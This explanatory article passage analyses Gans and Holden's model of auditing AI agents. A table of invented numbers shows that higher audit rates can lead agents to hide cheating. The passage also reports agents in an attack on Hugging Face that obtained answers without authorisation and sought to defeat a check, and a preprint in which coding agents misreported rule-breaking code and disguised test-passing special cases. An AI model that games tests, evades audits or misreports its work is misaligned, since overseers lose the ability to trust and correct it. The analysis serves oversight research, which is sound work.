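Gans and Holden conclude that rare audits can deter every type of agent in their model if the evidence survives attempts to hide it, the agent can't learn in advance which runs the provider will audit, and the penalty is large enough. The penalty usually has to be more than the loss of the reward.

In a simplified example with invented numbers, an agent has a task that it can't complete honestly. It scores 0 if it stops and 1 if it cheats. If an audit catches it cheating, it loses that 1 and another 10. An audit catches open cheating 94.8 per cent of the time. Hiding the evidence lowers the agent's score by 0.5 and cuts that rate to 20 per cent.

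| Share of runs audited | Expected gain from cheating openly | Expected gain from cheating and hiding it | What the agent does | Chance of catching it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 0.69 | 0.43 | Cheats openly | 2.8% |
| 10% | −0.04 | 0.28 | Cheats and hides it | 2.0% |
| 25% | −1.61 | −0.05 | Stops | None needed |

Raising the audit rate from 3 to 10 per cent more than triples the auditing work but catches fewer violations, because the agent now finds it worthwhile to hide them. An auditor who saw the number of finds fall could easily conclude that behaviour had improved. Gans and Holden describe this effect, in which stronger auditing deters some agents and makes the remaining violations better hidden.

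Now suppose that the 0.5 lets the agent erase all the evidence. Cheating is then worth 0.5 to the agent regardless of the audit rate or the size of the penalty, so the provider has to make erasure harder or cheating less attractive. Giving the agent 0.6 for reporting that the task can't be done would be enough, as long as the provider audits often enough to deter open cheating (10 per cent of runs would do). Without that credit, and with no penalty beyond losing the reward, the agent would cheat even if the provider audited every run, because it would have nothing to lose and audits would still miss 5 per cent of open cheating.

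Gans and Holden apply their conditions to the attack on Hugging Face. Many of the agents already had the test's answers by unauthorised means. They expected from the benchmark's published description that there would be a check on whether they had used the intended vulnerability, and they looked for ways to defeat the check. OpenAI's grader did not include one. Expecting an audit changed the agents' behaviour, but much of the change was towards concealment.

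The case fits the model, but the model came afterwards, so this is not much of a test. As Market Business News points out, the paper doesn't test its proposed controls in a working company network. The model also gives the main role to a provider that can write penalties into an agent's objective, which an operator that buys access to a finished AI model can't do. And if the customer worries that the operator's staff falsify the records, the usual limits on punishing people apply again.

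*Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*, a 2026 preprint, describes laboratory tests of coding agents whose every action was recorded outside their container, where they couldn't tamper with the record. The agents still concealed things in their reports and code. Their reports described rule-breaking code as compliant in 22 per cent of cases, and 33 per cent of solutions disguised a special case, written to get past the tests, as a general rule. The log preserved the evidence, as Gans and Holden's condition requires, but a reviewer would still have had to recognise it. An auditor who plants false records should therefore include some in which every entry is true and the deception is in the code.
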